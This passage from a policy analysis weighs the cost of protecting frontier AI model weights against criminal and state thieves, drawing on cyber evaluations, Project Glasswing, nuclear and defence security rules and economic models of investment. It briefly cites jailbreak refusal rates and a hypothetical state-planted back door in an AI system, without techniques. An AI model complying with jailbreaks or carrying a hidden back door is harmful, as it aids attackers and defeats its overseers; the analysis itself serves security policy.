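The easiest way for a criminal to get a capable model without safeguards is to download one. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models had 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short exercises and nearly seven on simulated networks. The models' safeguards barely hindered the testing.

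CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2, from June, had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, in February. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, later estimated the gap at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. Barry used a different measure, so his higher figure doesn't mean the gap has widened.

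The gap may be larger for the hardest work. Kimi K3 slightly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, which would put it about five months behind. But when UK AISI and CAISI tested whether models could turn known flaws in a web browser into working attacks, Kimi K3 gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. TechInformed reported that Moonshot AI has since released Kimi K3's weights.

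If a gap of 4 to 7 months also held for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, anyone could download a model of similar ability between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

Criminals might gain a closed model's abilities sooner by getting around its safeguards. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its own tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. If a state stole a model's weights and the copy leaked, criminals would have the latest abilities at once. A developer that doesn't defend against states could therefore strengthen its criminal attackers.

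Attacks outside the laboratory have been much less sophisticated than the tests. Since September 2026, the NCSC has recorded several break-ins and disruptions by attackers using autonomous security-testing tools, some of them free to download. The attackers exploited simple, long-standing weaknesses rather than new flaws, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. They paired the tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A developer at SL3 should already have fixed most such weaknesses, so these incidents are weak evidence that it now needs SL4.

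### Which part of the saving would disappear

Some SL4 measures, including isolated storage, strict software review and a hardware limit on outgoing data, protect against skilled hacking by any attacker. If criminals could hack as well as a state's team, a developer would need these measures even if it ignored states. Ignoring states would then no longer save the developer the cost of replacing software that fails the review, which may be one of SL4's largest costs.

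Other measures protect mainly against advantages that an AI model can't supply, such as the ability to plant an agent on a company's staff. A language model might help write a false CV, but it can't provide a trained agent or years of support for one. It also can't give a gang the legal power to make a telephone company or chip supplier cooperate. AI may help criminals tamper with a supplier's software, but secretly altering hardware still requires access to a factory or a shipment. A developer could therefore still save money on hardware audits and on the search for planted staff. The risk of bribery has little effect on these savings, because SL3 already has to guard against it.

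States are using AI too. The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure over the next two years, probably by hostile states, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. If states improve as fast as criminals, SL3 and SL4 will both have to become stronger, and the difference in cost between them could stay the same or grow. The AISI results would still matter, because a developer would have to spend more than RAND's 2024 version of SL3 requires just to keep criminals out.

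### AI that finds and repairs flaws

AI could also make defence cheaper. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

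Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 possible serious flaws in more than 1,000 projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws Anthropic had told them about. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

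In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier found the low number of repairs suspicious and objected that Anthropic had withheld the details. Anthropic says that publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, and that many maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for repairs. This reasonably explains a count made in May, but outsiders still have to rely on Anthropic's figures.

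Google's case for stopping at SL2+ rests partly on the hope that automated defence will limit the harm from AI cyber attacks. The slow repairs are also evidence against that hope, because AI had sped up the discovery of flaws much more than their repair, and an attacker only needs to find a flaw.

An AI developer is better placed than a volunteer to repair software flaws because it has paid engineers, controls its own code and can use its newest model before anyone else. Companies using Anthropic's security tool with Claude Opus 4.7 repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies fixing their own code. The same kind of tool could make SL4's software review much cheaper, although a developer would still depend on open-source packages and might have to repair them itself. Such a tool would do little to reduce the cost of guards, background checks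 or redesigned chips.

The evidence so far suggests that stopping sub-state attackers is becoming more expensive. Between April and December 2026, the best result in AISI's tests went from three completions in ten attempts on a weakly defended network to twelve in twelve on a hardened one, and open models were only months behind. Project Glasswing shows that defenders can find far more flaws than before, but no developer has published evidence that AI has reduced the cost of reaching SL3 or SL4. Developers with the staff to fix flaws quickly may gain more from AI than their attackers, especially once they have cleared the backlog of old flaws.

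## What security rules cost in nuclear power, defence contracting and secret research

AI developers have published little about what their security costs, but organisations in three other fields have faced a similar choice about which attackers to plan for and left some record of what security cost them. US law excuses nuclear plant operators from defending against enemy states. Defence contractors have to provide whatever protection their customer specifies. The scientists who built the atomic bomb worked under secrecy rules meant to keep out foreign spies.

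### Who has to defend a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, requires each plant to be able to repel a specified attack, called the design basis threat. The NRC sets the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics. The design basis threat is the attack the NRC thinks a plant must withstand to protect the public adequately, not the worst attack possible.

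Since 1967, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations have excused nuclear plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. NRC officials said the rule arose from concern that Cuba might attack a plant in Florida, according to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

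The rule resembles AI developers' decision to leave the most capable states out of scope, but it leaves the excluded attacks to the federal government, which is responsible for defending plants against enemies. The NRC works with other agencies on threats that guards cannot handle, such as an attack from the air. AI developers have no comparable assurance that a government will defend against the states they exclude.

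Terrorists became harder to distinguish from enemies after the attacks of September 2001, because a terrorist group might use weapons normally associated with armies. In April 2003, the NRC added more attackers, more weapons and a larger truck bomb to the design basis threat. It did not use the enemy rule to excuse plants from defending against groups such as al-Qaeda, but it said that private guards could not reasonably be expected to stop every threat.

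### The 2006 review of the nuclear threat

GAO examined whether the NRC had based the 2003 threat on intelligence or on what the industry considered reasonable to defend against. NRC staff had sent a draft to the industry in January 2003 and asked what the defences would cost. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected to several parts of the draft.

| Part of the threat | Industry's objection | Staff's response | Commissioners' decision |
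|---|---|---|---|
| Truck bomb | A bomb that large was unlikely, and some sites lacked the land for barriers | Reduced it to the size the industry proposed | Accepted the smaller bomb |
| Weapons | Defending against one of them would cost $1 million to $7 million per site, plus up to $2 million a year | Removed several but kept others | Removed two more |
| Violent insider | Defences would cost $2 million to $8 million per site, plus $5 million a year for staff | Kept it | Let plants reduce the risk by screening and monitoring employees |

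The extra staff for insider defences would have cost $5 million a year at each of the 65 sites, or $325 million a year in total. The industry said it had spent just over $1.2 billion on all security improvements since September 2001, or about $18 million per site. The extra staff would have cost more than that within four years. Both estimates came from the industry, which had an interest in making security look expensive.

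GAO found the NRC's process generally logical, and the number of attackers matched the staff's reading of intelligence about terrorist cells. But the staff had made changes the industry wanted even though the intelligence had not changed. GAO concluded that this made it appear that the industry's view of what was reasonable had shaped the threat assessment, but it did not conclude that the industry had dictated the result.

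The NRC replied that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of how reasonable the defences were, not from the industry's objections. It said it had consulted the industry before finishing its threat assessment only to save time after the 2001 attacks, and had since gone back to finishing the assessment first. GAO still wanted a separate office to handle the industry's comments.

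The commissioners' reasons for removing the last two weapons from the threat show how easily cost and need are confused. One commissioner considered the weapons typical of an enemy of the United States. Another agreed that their use had become more likely but wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably defend against them. A commissioner who wanted to keep one of the weapons thought the defence was affordable. GAO asked the NRC to set criteria for what was unreasonable to expect of private guards. The NRC answered that detailed criteria would restrict the commissioners' discretion and that the commissioners had already explained their decisions in their voting records.

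Critics outside government were harsher. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian, of the campaign group Project On Government Oversight, accused the industry of inappropriate influence and said the commissioners had removed commonly used weapons, including rocket-propelled grenades.

The Department of Energy also runs sites where an attack could release radioactive material. It used similar intelligence to set the number of attackers, but its threat included weapons that the NRC's did not. GAO judged that adding those weapons to the NRC's threat would have forced commercial plants to take substantial further measures. The difference suggests that the NRC based its limit partly on the burden on private companies, and not only on what terrorists could do.

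Because Google has put no figure on its "costs to innovation", outsiders likewise cannot tell how far its choice of attackers depends on cost.

### Mock attacks and the limits of the nuclear comparison

The NRC also tests whether the spending works by having teams of mock attackers try to reach equipment whose destruction would release radiation. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reports that the NRC had planned to test each plant every three years instead of every eight, and that Congress made the three-year schedule law in 2005. GAO (2006) testified that the NRC had tested 27 of the 65 sites under the new programme by 30 March 2006.

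Sites generally did well, but in one exercise the attackers destroyed three of their four targets. The operator agreed to move its guards and add locks to slow intruders. Such tests give a regulator evidence about what a security budget buys, but passing shows only that a plant can stop attacks similar to the design basis threat.

The nuclear comparison fails most clearly on the threat from states. Operators of American plants don't have to defend against attacks by states, but the armed forces deter much of that danger because a government that sent soldiers to attack a plant would risk war. The armed forces offer much weaker protection for model weights, because a government's hackers can steal them from abroad, perhaps without the owner noticing.

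Plant operators also work at a slower pace than AI developers. They had 18 months to make the 2003 changes, while their reactors kept producing the same electricity. An AI developer could release several models in that time. Some plants sell power at regulated prices that can include approved security costs, whereas AI developers generally have to keep their prices competitive.

### What certification costs defence contractors

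The US Department of Defense has a more detailed record of costs. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) applies to companies that hold unclassified but sensitive government information on their own computers. It has three levels:

- Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, and companies assess themselves every year.
- Level 2 has 110 requirements. Depending on the contract, companies assess themselves or hire an independent assessor every three years.
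- Level 3 adds 24 requirements, designed with advanced persistent threats in mind, and government staff do the assessment.

The estimates below are per company. Most come from the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that established the programme. The Level 3 figures for small companies come from DefenseScoop's report on the earlier proposed rule.

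| Level | Medium or large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment | $4,042 a year | $5,977 a year |
| Level 2, self-assessment | $48,827 over three years | $37,196 over three years |
| Level 2, independent assessment | $117,768 over three years | $104,670 over three years |
| Level 3, security measures | $21.1 million, plus $4.12 million a year | $2.7 million, plus $490,000 a year |
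| Level 3, government assessment | $44,445 over three years | More than $10,000 |

The figures for Levels 1 and 2 cover only the cost of proving compliance. The Department of Defense left out the cost of the security measures themselves because earlier rules had already required them, in most cases since 2017. But many companies had not followed those rules. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of security rules in seven settings, describes a 2019 audit that found a sample of contractors had not consistently put the required protections in place. Some lacked multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Such a company would have to spend far more than the table shows to pass Level 2.

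The Level 3 estimate is the closest of the three to the extra cost of planning for stronger attackers, because it includes new equipment, software and labour. A medium or large company would spend about $62 million on the measures over ten years. That is a serious expense for a parts manufacturer but a small one for a leading AI developer, which might spend more than that in a single year on the security staff for SL4 alone.

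The Level 3 figures are not an estimate of what SL4 would cost, though, because Level 3 protects sensitive documents on ordinary company networks, without the isolated storage or hardware egress limits that SL4 requires. The figures are also forecasts made before companies had gone through the process, and they don't measure how much the rules slow engineers down.

### Contractors' objections and the effect of a common requirement

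When a Department of Defense contract requires certification, the Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025) bars officials from awarding it to a bidder who lacks the required level. The main contractor must also pass the requirement on to any subcontractor that will hold the protected information.

All eligible bidders for such a contract therefore have to meet the same standard, so a careful company no longer loses to a cheaper rival that skipped the security work. Bidders can also include the cost of security in their prices, which passes part of it to the government.

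A common standard is harder on small contractors than on large ones, because a small contractor may have only one or two contracts over which to spread the cost. The Department of Defense also expects a Level 1 assessment to cost small companies more, because small companies are likely to hire outside specialists, at about $260 an hour. It estimated that the 2025 rule would affect more than 337,000 contractors and subcontractors, nearly 230,000 of them small, according to Faegre Drinker's *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement and Enforce Cybersecurity Standards*. *DoD Issues CMMC Final Rule*, by the law firm Taft, gives the department's estimate of the total cost as about $39 billion over ten years.

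The SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that represents small businesses, raised their concerns when the department first proposed the programme (*DOD Issues Final CMMC Rule*, 2024). In comments on the later contract rule, companies asked for more time for new bidders, exemptions for some small suppliers and relief in exceptional circumstances. One warned that a rule without such relief could harm the military programmes it was meant to protect. Contractors also objected to a proposed duty to report any "lapses in information security", which they considered unclear.

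The department dropped the reporting duty because another rule already required companies to report security incidents. It refused to give new bidders extra time or create an exemption for exceptional circumstances, saying the 2024 rule did not allow either. Companies that fall slightly short of Level 2 or 3 can still win a contract if they fix the remaining problems within 180 days. *DOD considers costs for small businesses to comply with CMMC AQ requirements* (Friedman, 2025) reports that the department is also introducing the requirements over three years, partly to limit the cost to small companies.

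A thief can copy a weapon design as easily as an AI model, so in this respect defence contracting resembles AI development more than nuclear power does. But the Department of Defense can insist on security and help pay for it because it is a dominant customer with a steady need for weapons and supplies. An AI developer with mostly private customers could avoid the security requirements by turning down government work.

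The programme's timetable would also be very slow for AI. The Department of Defense announced CMMC in 2019, and the requirement will not apply to all relevant new contracts until November 2028.

The security measures don't transfer directly either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that common standards, including the one behind CMMC Level 2, were not designed for training AI models. Chips in a training cluster exchange so much data that the usual ways of inspecting network traffic may not work. Stopping a training run to investigate an intrusion also wastes expensive computing time. A cost estimate based on a contractor's office network would miss both problems.

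### What made companies comply

Mitch and colleagues looked for common features in the rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, electricity grids, health records, payment cards, defence contractors and government cloud services. In most of these industries, companies had spent too little on security because it was expensive and other people would suffer much of the harm from a failure. The rules gave companies a reason to spend more by penalising those that fell short or rewarding those that complied.

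Voluntary reliability standards did not work well for the US electricity grid. Some companies did not fully follow the standards an industry body had set, and one weak company could endanger the whole network. After the largest blackout in the grid's history, in 2003, Congress gave the body power to penalise companies that broke the standards.

The payment card industry enforced common standards without a law requiring them. Card companies, banks and shops depend on one another, and fraud at one business can damage trust in the others. An AI developer might have less reason to hold its rivals to common standards, since the public could suffer most of the harm from a stolen model.

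Independent checks mattered as well as penalties. When US health officials stopped relying on self-assessment and began auditing a sample of organisations, they found many lacked basic protections for electronic records. Enforcement also needs enough staff. The number of health privacy investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. Regulators in most of the industries used penalties sparingly and usually gave companies a chance to fix problems first.

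Mitch and colleagues judged that mandatory government standards for AI would offer the best chance of protection against states but place the heaviest burden on developers. Conditions on federal contracts would burden the industry less but cover only the developers that wanted the work. If the conditions were too strict, some developers might leave, so the government might have to weaken them.

This evidence shows more about how to get companies to follow a rule than about whether the rule keeps attackers out. Mitch and colleagues did not have enough public data on security failures to say which system protected best, and they spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies. Their findings still weaken the claim that protection against states is impossible unless every developer volunteers, because governments and industry bodies have made reluctant companies adopt common standards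 before.

### Compartmentalisation at Los Alamos

Although nuclear plants and defence contractors provide little evidence about how security rules affect the speed of research, the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, provides some. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted each person to know only what they needed for their own job. But Robert Oppenheimer, who directed its bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, thought physicists had to talk to one another to solve the problem.

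They compromised by isolating Los Alamos from the outside world, with fences, censored mail and limits on travel, while letting scientists inside discuss work across groups and attend a regular colloquium on the laboratory's progress. Most other Manhattan Project sites kept stricter divisions. The arrangement resembles an AI research enclave that strictly limits what leaves but lets the people inside work together.

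Even these rules were too strict for some scientists. The physicist Edward Condon resigned as Oppenheimer's deputy after about six weeks, partly because of the security policy. Leo Szilard, who worked on the project in Chicago, told Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had seriously delayed the bomb. His claim can't be tested directly, and he had opposed Groves throughout the project.

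The physicist Richard Feynman's memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985) gives a more specific account. Young army technicians at Los Alamos were running calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and had solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the project to them, they solved nine problems in three months, about nine times as fast.

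This is a rare before-and-after comparison of research output, but other things changed besides the secrecy. Feynman had taken over the group, and the technicians had found a way to run several problems at once. He credits many of the improvements to their new understanding of the work, which is plausible, but he was recalling events from decades earlier. The nine-fold increase therefore can't be used to measure how much secrecy had slowed the work.

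Secrecy also caused a safety problem at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee. Feynman recalled that workers there did not know that storing too much enriched uranium together could start a nuclear reaction. The engineers could redesign the plant only after Los Alamos persuaded the army to let Feynman explain the danger.

Groves denied that compartmentalisation slowed the work, arguing in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), that it made the project more efficient by keeping people focused on their own tasks. That may have been true of factory work, where managers could define each task in advance, but it is less convincing for Los Alamos. In 1944, scientists there found that their planned plutonium bomb would not work, and the laboratory quickly reorganised around a different design. People who already knew something about other groups' work could probably move between tasks more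 easily.

### What the spies took

The Soviet Union obtained the bomb's secrets despite the security at Los Alamos, where its sources included the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass. Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) reports estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying.

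Open discussion may have helped the spies, but stricter compartmentalisation would not necessarily have stopped the worst leak, because Fuchs worked on the plutonium bomb and needed to know much of what he gave away. Better vetting might have kept him out with little disruption to the other researchers. Compartmentalisation would have been more useful against people such as Greenglass, who needed to know only a small part of the design for his work.

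Los Alamos is a better precedent for protecting research ideas than for protecting model weights, because a spy could memorize the bomb's main features. The disputes there support the concern that strict secrecy slows research, but they don't show that protecting weights would slow it as much.

The Manhattan Project also had advantages that an AI company lacks. The government paid for it, it had no customers to lose, and wartime loyalty gave scientists a reason to accept restrictions. Unhappy AI researchers can leave for a less restrictive rival. On the other hand, a state that stole a finished model could start using it as soon as it had enough suitable chips, whereas the Soviet Union needed four years to produce plutonium and build a bomb after stealing the design.

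## Economic models of one developer protecting more than its rivals

When no customer or regulator imposes a common security standard, each AI developer has to work out what it would gain by protecting its models better than its rivals protect theirs. Google says society gains little unless the whole field does the same, and Anthropic says a careful developer could fall behind its rivals. Economic models can show which assumptions these claims depend on, but not whether they are true. Most of the figures in the examples below are invented.

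### What a company would spend to protect itself

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, leaving rivals' security out of the question. They used these quantities:

- λ is the money the company loses if a thief succeeds.
- t is the probability that someone attacks, and L = t × λ.
- v is the information's vulnerability, the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra.
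- z is the extra spending on security.
- S(z, v) is the probability that an attack succeeds after that spending.

Without extra spending, the company expects to lose vL. Spending z lowers the expected loss by [v − S(z, v)] × L, so the net gain is [v − S(z, v)] × L − z. Each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before, so the company should stop spending when the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

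S is the probability of a breach after a firm spends z dollars on security, and v is the probability if it spends nothing. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of the function S, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss with no spending. It is often much lower. For S = v / (αz + 1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys, it never exceeds 25 per cent.

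The 37 per cent limit applies only if some basic security is already in place, the extra security has no fixed cost, the company cares only about average losses, and the possible loss is not catastrophic. Gordon and Loeb say that they did not design the model for national assets. A secure building for model weights has a large fixed cost, and theft of a dangerous model could be catastrophic, so a developer can't use the limit to decide how much to spend on protection against states.

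Their other family of functions, S = v^(αz + 1), gives some support to the "too expensive" claim, because spending achieves very little when the information is extremely vulnerable. In one of their examples, a company should spend nothing extra if an attack has more than about a 70 per cent chance of success. If top-priority state operations fit this pattern, a developer might reasonably give up on stopping them. But nobody has measured how quickly spending reduces a state's chance of stealing model weights, so it isn't known which family fits better.

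### Why a company underspends when others bear the harm

Suppose a state is certain to attack a developer and has an 80 per cent chance of success. A successful theft would cost the developer $1 billion, and the first $200 million of extra security would halve that chance. With the simple form of S above, the developer should spend exactly $200 million and accept the remaining 40 per cent risk.

Now suppose the theft would also do $3 billion of harm to other people. The best amount to spend, counting everyone's losses, is $600 million, which would cut the risk to 20 per cent. The extra $400 million would reduce the expected harm to other people by $600 million but the developer's own expected loss by only $200 million, so a developer that considers only its own losses won't spend it.

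Fixed costs widen the gap. Spending its preferred $200 million gives the developer a net gain of $200 million, so it would build nothing if it first had to pay more than that in fixed costs, such as for a secure site. Society would still gain from the project with fixed costs of up to $1.8 billion.

Economists call harm to outsiders an externality. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warned that externalities can make it rational for private companies to underspend on security. In the proposal published by IFP, Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that hides a back door in a company's AI system to use in a war. The company's profits don't suffer in peacetime, so it has little financial reason to look for the back door.

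*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society. It recommends public investment in security measures that companies can't justify commercially, and participants ranked public-private partnerships sixth in importance. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and could gain from some of the recommendations.

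A developer that calls SL4 too expensive may therefore be right that it costs more than it would save the company, even if it is worth the cost to society. In that case, the externality gives governments a reason to share the cost or require the protection, and the developer's refusal to pay is weak evidence that the protection isn't worth having.

### Three equally capable developers

Google's claim concerns the benefit to society, so testing it requires more than one target. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and a state tries to steal all three. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that it succeeds against each developer. If the three attempts are independent, the probability that the state gets at least one model is

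1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃).

At first each developer has an 80 per cent chance of losing its model. Strong security cuts that to 20 per cent.

| Developers with strong security | Chance that the state gets at least one model | Reduction from the last developer to join |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | |
| One | 96.8% | 2.4 points |
| Two | 87.2% | 9.6 points |
| Three | 48.8% | 38.4 points |

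This supports Google's position. A developer that cuts its own risk by three quarters barely lowers the state's overall chance of success, because the state can still steal from the other two. Each developer that joins lowers that chance by four times as much as the one before. The state still succeeds almost half the time when all three take part, so a common standard also has to be high.

The 2.4-point reduction depends heavily on how insecure the rivals are. If each rival had a 50 per cent chance of losing its model, strong security at the remaining developer would reduce the state's chances by 15 points, from 95 to 80 per cent. If a rival had already published an equally capable model for anyone to download, the reduction would be zero.

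The result also depends on whether attacks on different developers succeed or fail independently. A state might have a single method that works against either every weakly protected developer or none. Its chance of success would then be 80 per cent at the start and the same after one developer improved its protection, but only 20 per cent after all three did. Shared weaknesses, such as a flaw in a chip that every developer uses, therefore strengthen the case for acting together.

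A small reduction in risk can still be worth the money. If the theft of any one model would do $100 billion of harm, a reduction of 2.4 percentage points would be worth $2.4 billion, four times the $600 million in the earlier example. Google's phrase "limited social utility" is accurate for these three developers, but to judge whether the protection is worth buying, Google would also have to estimate the harm and the cost.

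### One developer with a clear lead

The result changes if one developer's model is far better than the others. A state that wants that model can get it only from the leader, so the leader loses it with probability p₁, whatever the rivals do. Strong security at the leader reduces that probability from 80 to 20 per cent, a drop of 60 percentage points instead of 2.4.

The advantage of stronger security lasts only until someone else has an equally capable model. Suppose a developer leads its rivals by six months, and a state would otherwise steal its model at the start of that lead but could easily steal an equivalent from a rival at the end. If strong security prevents the early theft in 60 per cent of cases, it delays the state by six months in each of those cases, or about 3.6 months on average.

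AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, which gives a rough idea of how long such a delay could be. On the same assumptions, the average delay would be about 2.4 to 4.2 months. Defenders could use that time to repair software. The delay could matter more for a model that automates AI research, since the thief could use the model to build better ones before the rivals caught up.

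The claim that one developer's protection is useless alone is therefore roughly right for developers with similar models and weak security, but wrong for a developer with a clear lead. A developer also has to build the protection before it takes the lead, because reaching SL4 may take longer than the lead lasts.

### What a race adds

These examples leave out the speed a developer might lose by adding security. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. A simplified version with two teams shows why skipping precautions is dangerous.

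Let s be a team's level of safety, the probability that its AI would not cause a disaster. A team's speed is its ability minus s, and the leader's ability exceeds the follower's by Δ. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and the other team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e, between 0 and 1, measures the hostility between them.

If the leader has a lead of Δ and chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected value of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e) to the follower, where e is the level of hostility. The follower will therefore stay behind only if s is no higher than Δ / e, so halving the lead halves the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3, that level is 0.3 under complete hostility (e = 1) and 0.6 if hostility falls to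 0.5.

The danger in *Racing to the precipice* also grows with the number of teams, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

Anthropic's concern that the least careful developers would set the pace follows the same logic, and IFP makes a similar argument about American companies that invest heavily in security while their competitors do not. But Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first team gains an overwhelming advantage and that precautions slow a team down. A security measure that costs money without delaying research would not change the teams' positions in the race, unless the money would otherwise have bought more computing power. Guards and background checks probably fit that description better than a slow software review does.

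### How theft can destroy a lead

Racing models of this kind also assume that no team can steal another's work. If a thief can pass the leader's model to a rival, security slows the leader down but also protects Δ, so a developer has a competitive reason to pay for it. Gordon and Loeb count strategic information that reaches competitors as part of the company's own loss, so such theft isn't entirely an externality.

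Let T be the leader's head start in months and d the delay caused by better security. The probability that theft wipes out the lead is q₀ without the security and q₁ with it. The leader expects to keep (1 − q₀) × T months without the security and (1 − q₁) × (T − d) with it. The security helps it stay ahead as long as

d < T × (q₀ − q₁) / (1 − q₁).

With a six-month lead and the same 80 and 20 per cent risks, the leader could accept a delay of up to 4.5 months and still expect to keep more of its lead.

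That figure assumes every theft helps the rival the developer cares about. If only one theft in ten did, the acceptable delay would fall to about 11 days. An American developer worried about a Chinese competitor would therefore have a much stronger competitive reason to stop Chinese spies than one worried mainly about another American company. The formula also overstates the benefit if the thief gets only the weights, because the leader would still have the research ideas it needs to build the next model.

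### When each developer waits for the others

In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) studied companies whose safety depends partly on one another's precautions. An airline can check its own passengers' bags, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that checks nothing. When the companies are identical, there are often two stable outcomes, one in which they all invest in protection and one in which none does.

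AI developers could face the same problem if a theft from any one of them erased the advantage they all hold over a foreign competitor. Suppose there are two developers, and each would lose $1 billion if either one's model were stolen. Each has an 80 per cent chance of having its model stolen and, for simplicity, can eliminate that risk by spending $500 million on security.

If the other developer is protected, spending $500 million is worthwhile because it avoids an expected loss of $800 million. If the other is unprotected, there is an 80 per cent chance that the foreign competitor gets a model anyway, so spending avoids only $160 million of expected loss and the developer chooses not to spend. If neither spends, each expects to lose $960 million. If both spend, each pays $500 million and loses nothing more. Both developers would prefer that both spend, but neither wants to spend first.

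With three developers, the first to spend $500 million would avoid only $32 million of expected loss. Kunreuther and Heal found that in some situations, including computer security, the incentive to invest in protection approaches zero as the number of unprotected companies grows. In others it falls less, and an airline surrounded by careless ones can keep about 63 per cent of the benefit it would have had if no dangerous bags reached it from other airlines.

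Heal and Kunreuther (2007) showed in *Modeling interdependent risks* that a group can sometimes move everyone from the worse outcome to the better one. They looked for the smallest group whose investment would lead the rest to invest too. In the three-developer example, that group has two members. Once two are protected, the third will join without any law or promise, because spending $500 million lets it avoid an expected loss of $800 million.

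Real developers may be harder to persuade. The third might expect to lose less than the others, face higher costs, or plan to publish its weights. The two volunteers would then pay for protection, and the foreign competitor would still get a model.

Attackers may also switch targets. If a state wants only one model and chooses the easiest to steal, each developer has a reason to be slightly harder to steal from than its rivals. Security spending could then rise without any agreement between developers, though much of it would only divert the theft to another developer. How developers respond to a rival's poor security therefore depends partly on whether attackers want one model or as many as they can get.

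### Anthropic's conditional commitments

Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on its competitors. In the first two, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for instance by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic requires | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, along the lines of its industry recommendations, and delay its work if necessary while it has a significant lead |
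| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay its work if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying its work |

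The commitment about a lead fits the theft example well. Anthropic would aim for its strongest safeguards, including security at roughly SL4, when its own security matters most, and would no longer be bound once a rival caught up. But Anthropic might need months to become sure that it was ahead and months more to finish the safeguards, and a state could steal the model during that time. The theft could then end both the lead and the commitment.

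Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could help solve the waiting problem by assuring them that it won't take advantage of their caution. But Anthropic asks for evidence about every relevant competitor, so one careless company would release it from the promise. In the three-developer example, two developers have to move before joining becomes worthwhile for the third, but Anthropic would be the last to join. If the others made the same promise, all three could wait indefinitely without breaking it.

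Anthropic's promise to match competitors' better safeguards takes only one company to adopt an improvement first, and it also applies to less capable models. It could gradually raise the common standard as developers copied one another's improvements. The promise is more likely to spread cheap classifiers or better monitoring than to spread SL4, because Anthropic can decline a safeguard that would cost it more than it cost the competitor.

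Anthropic adds that it may also pause in situations these commitments don't cover, and would strongly consider doing so to reduce the risks from its models. This allows it to pause before its rivals do but doesn't require it to.

### Google's matching clause

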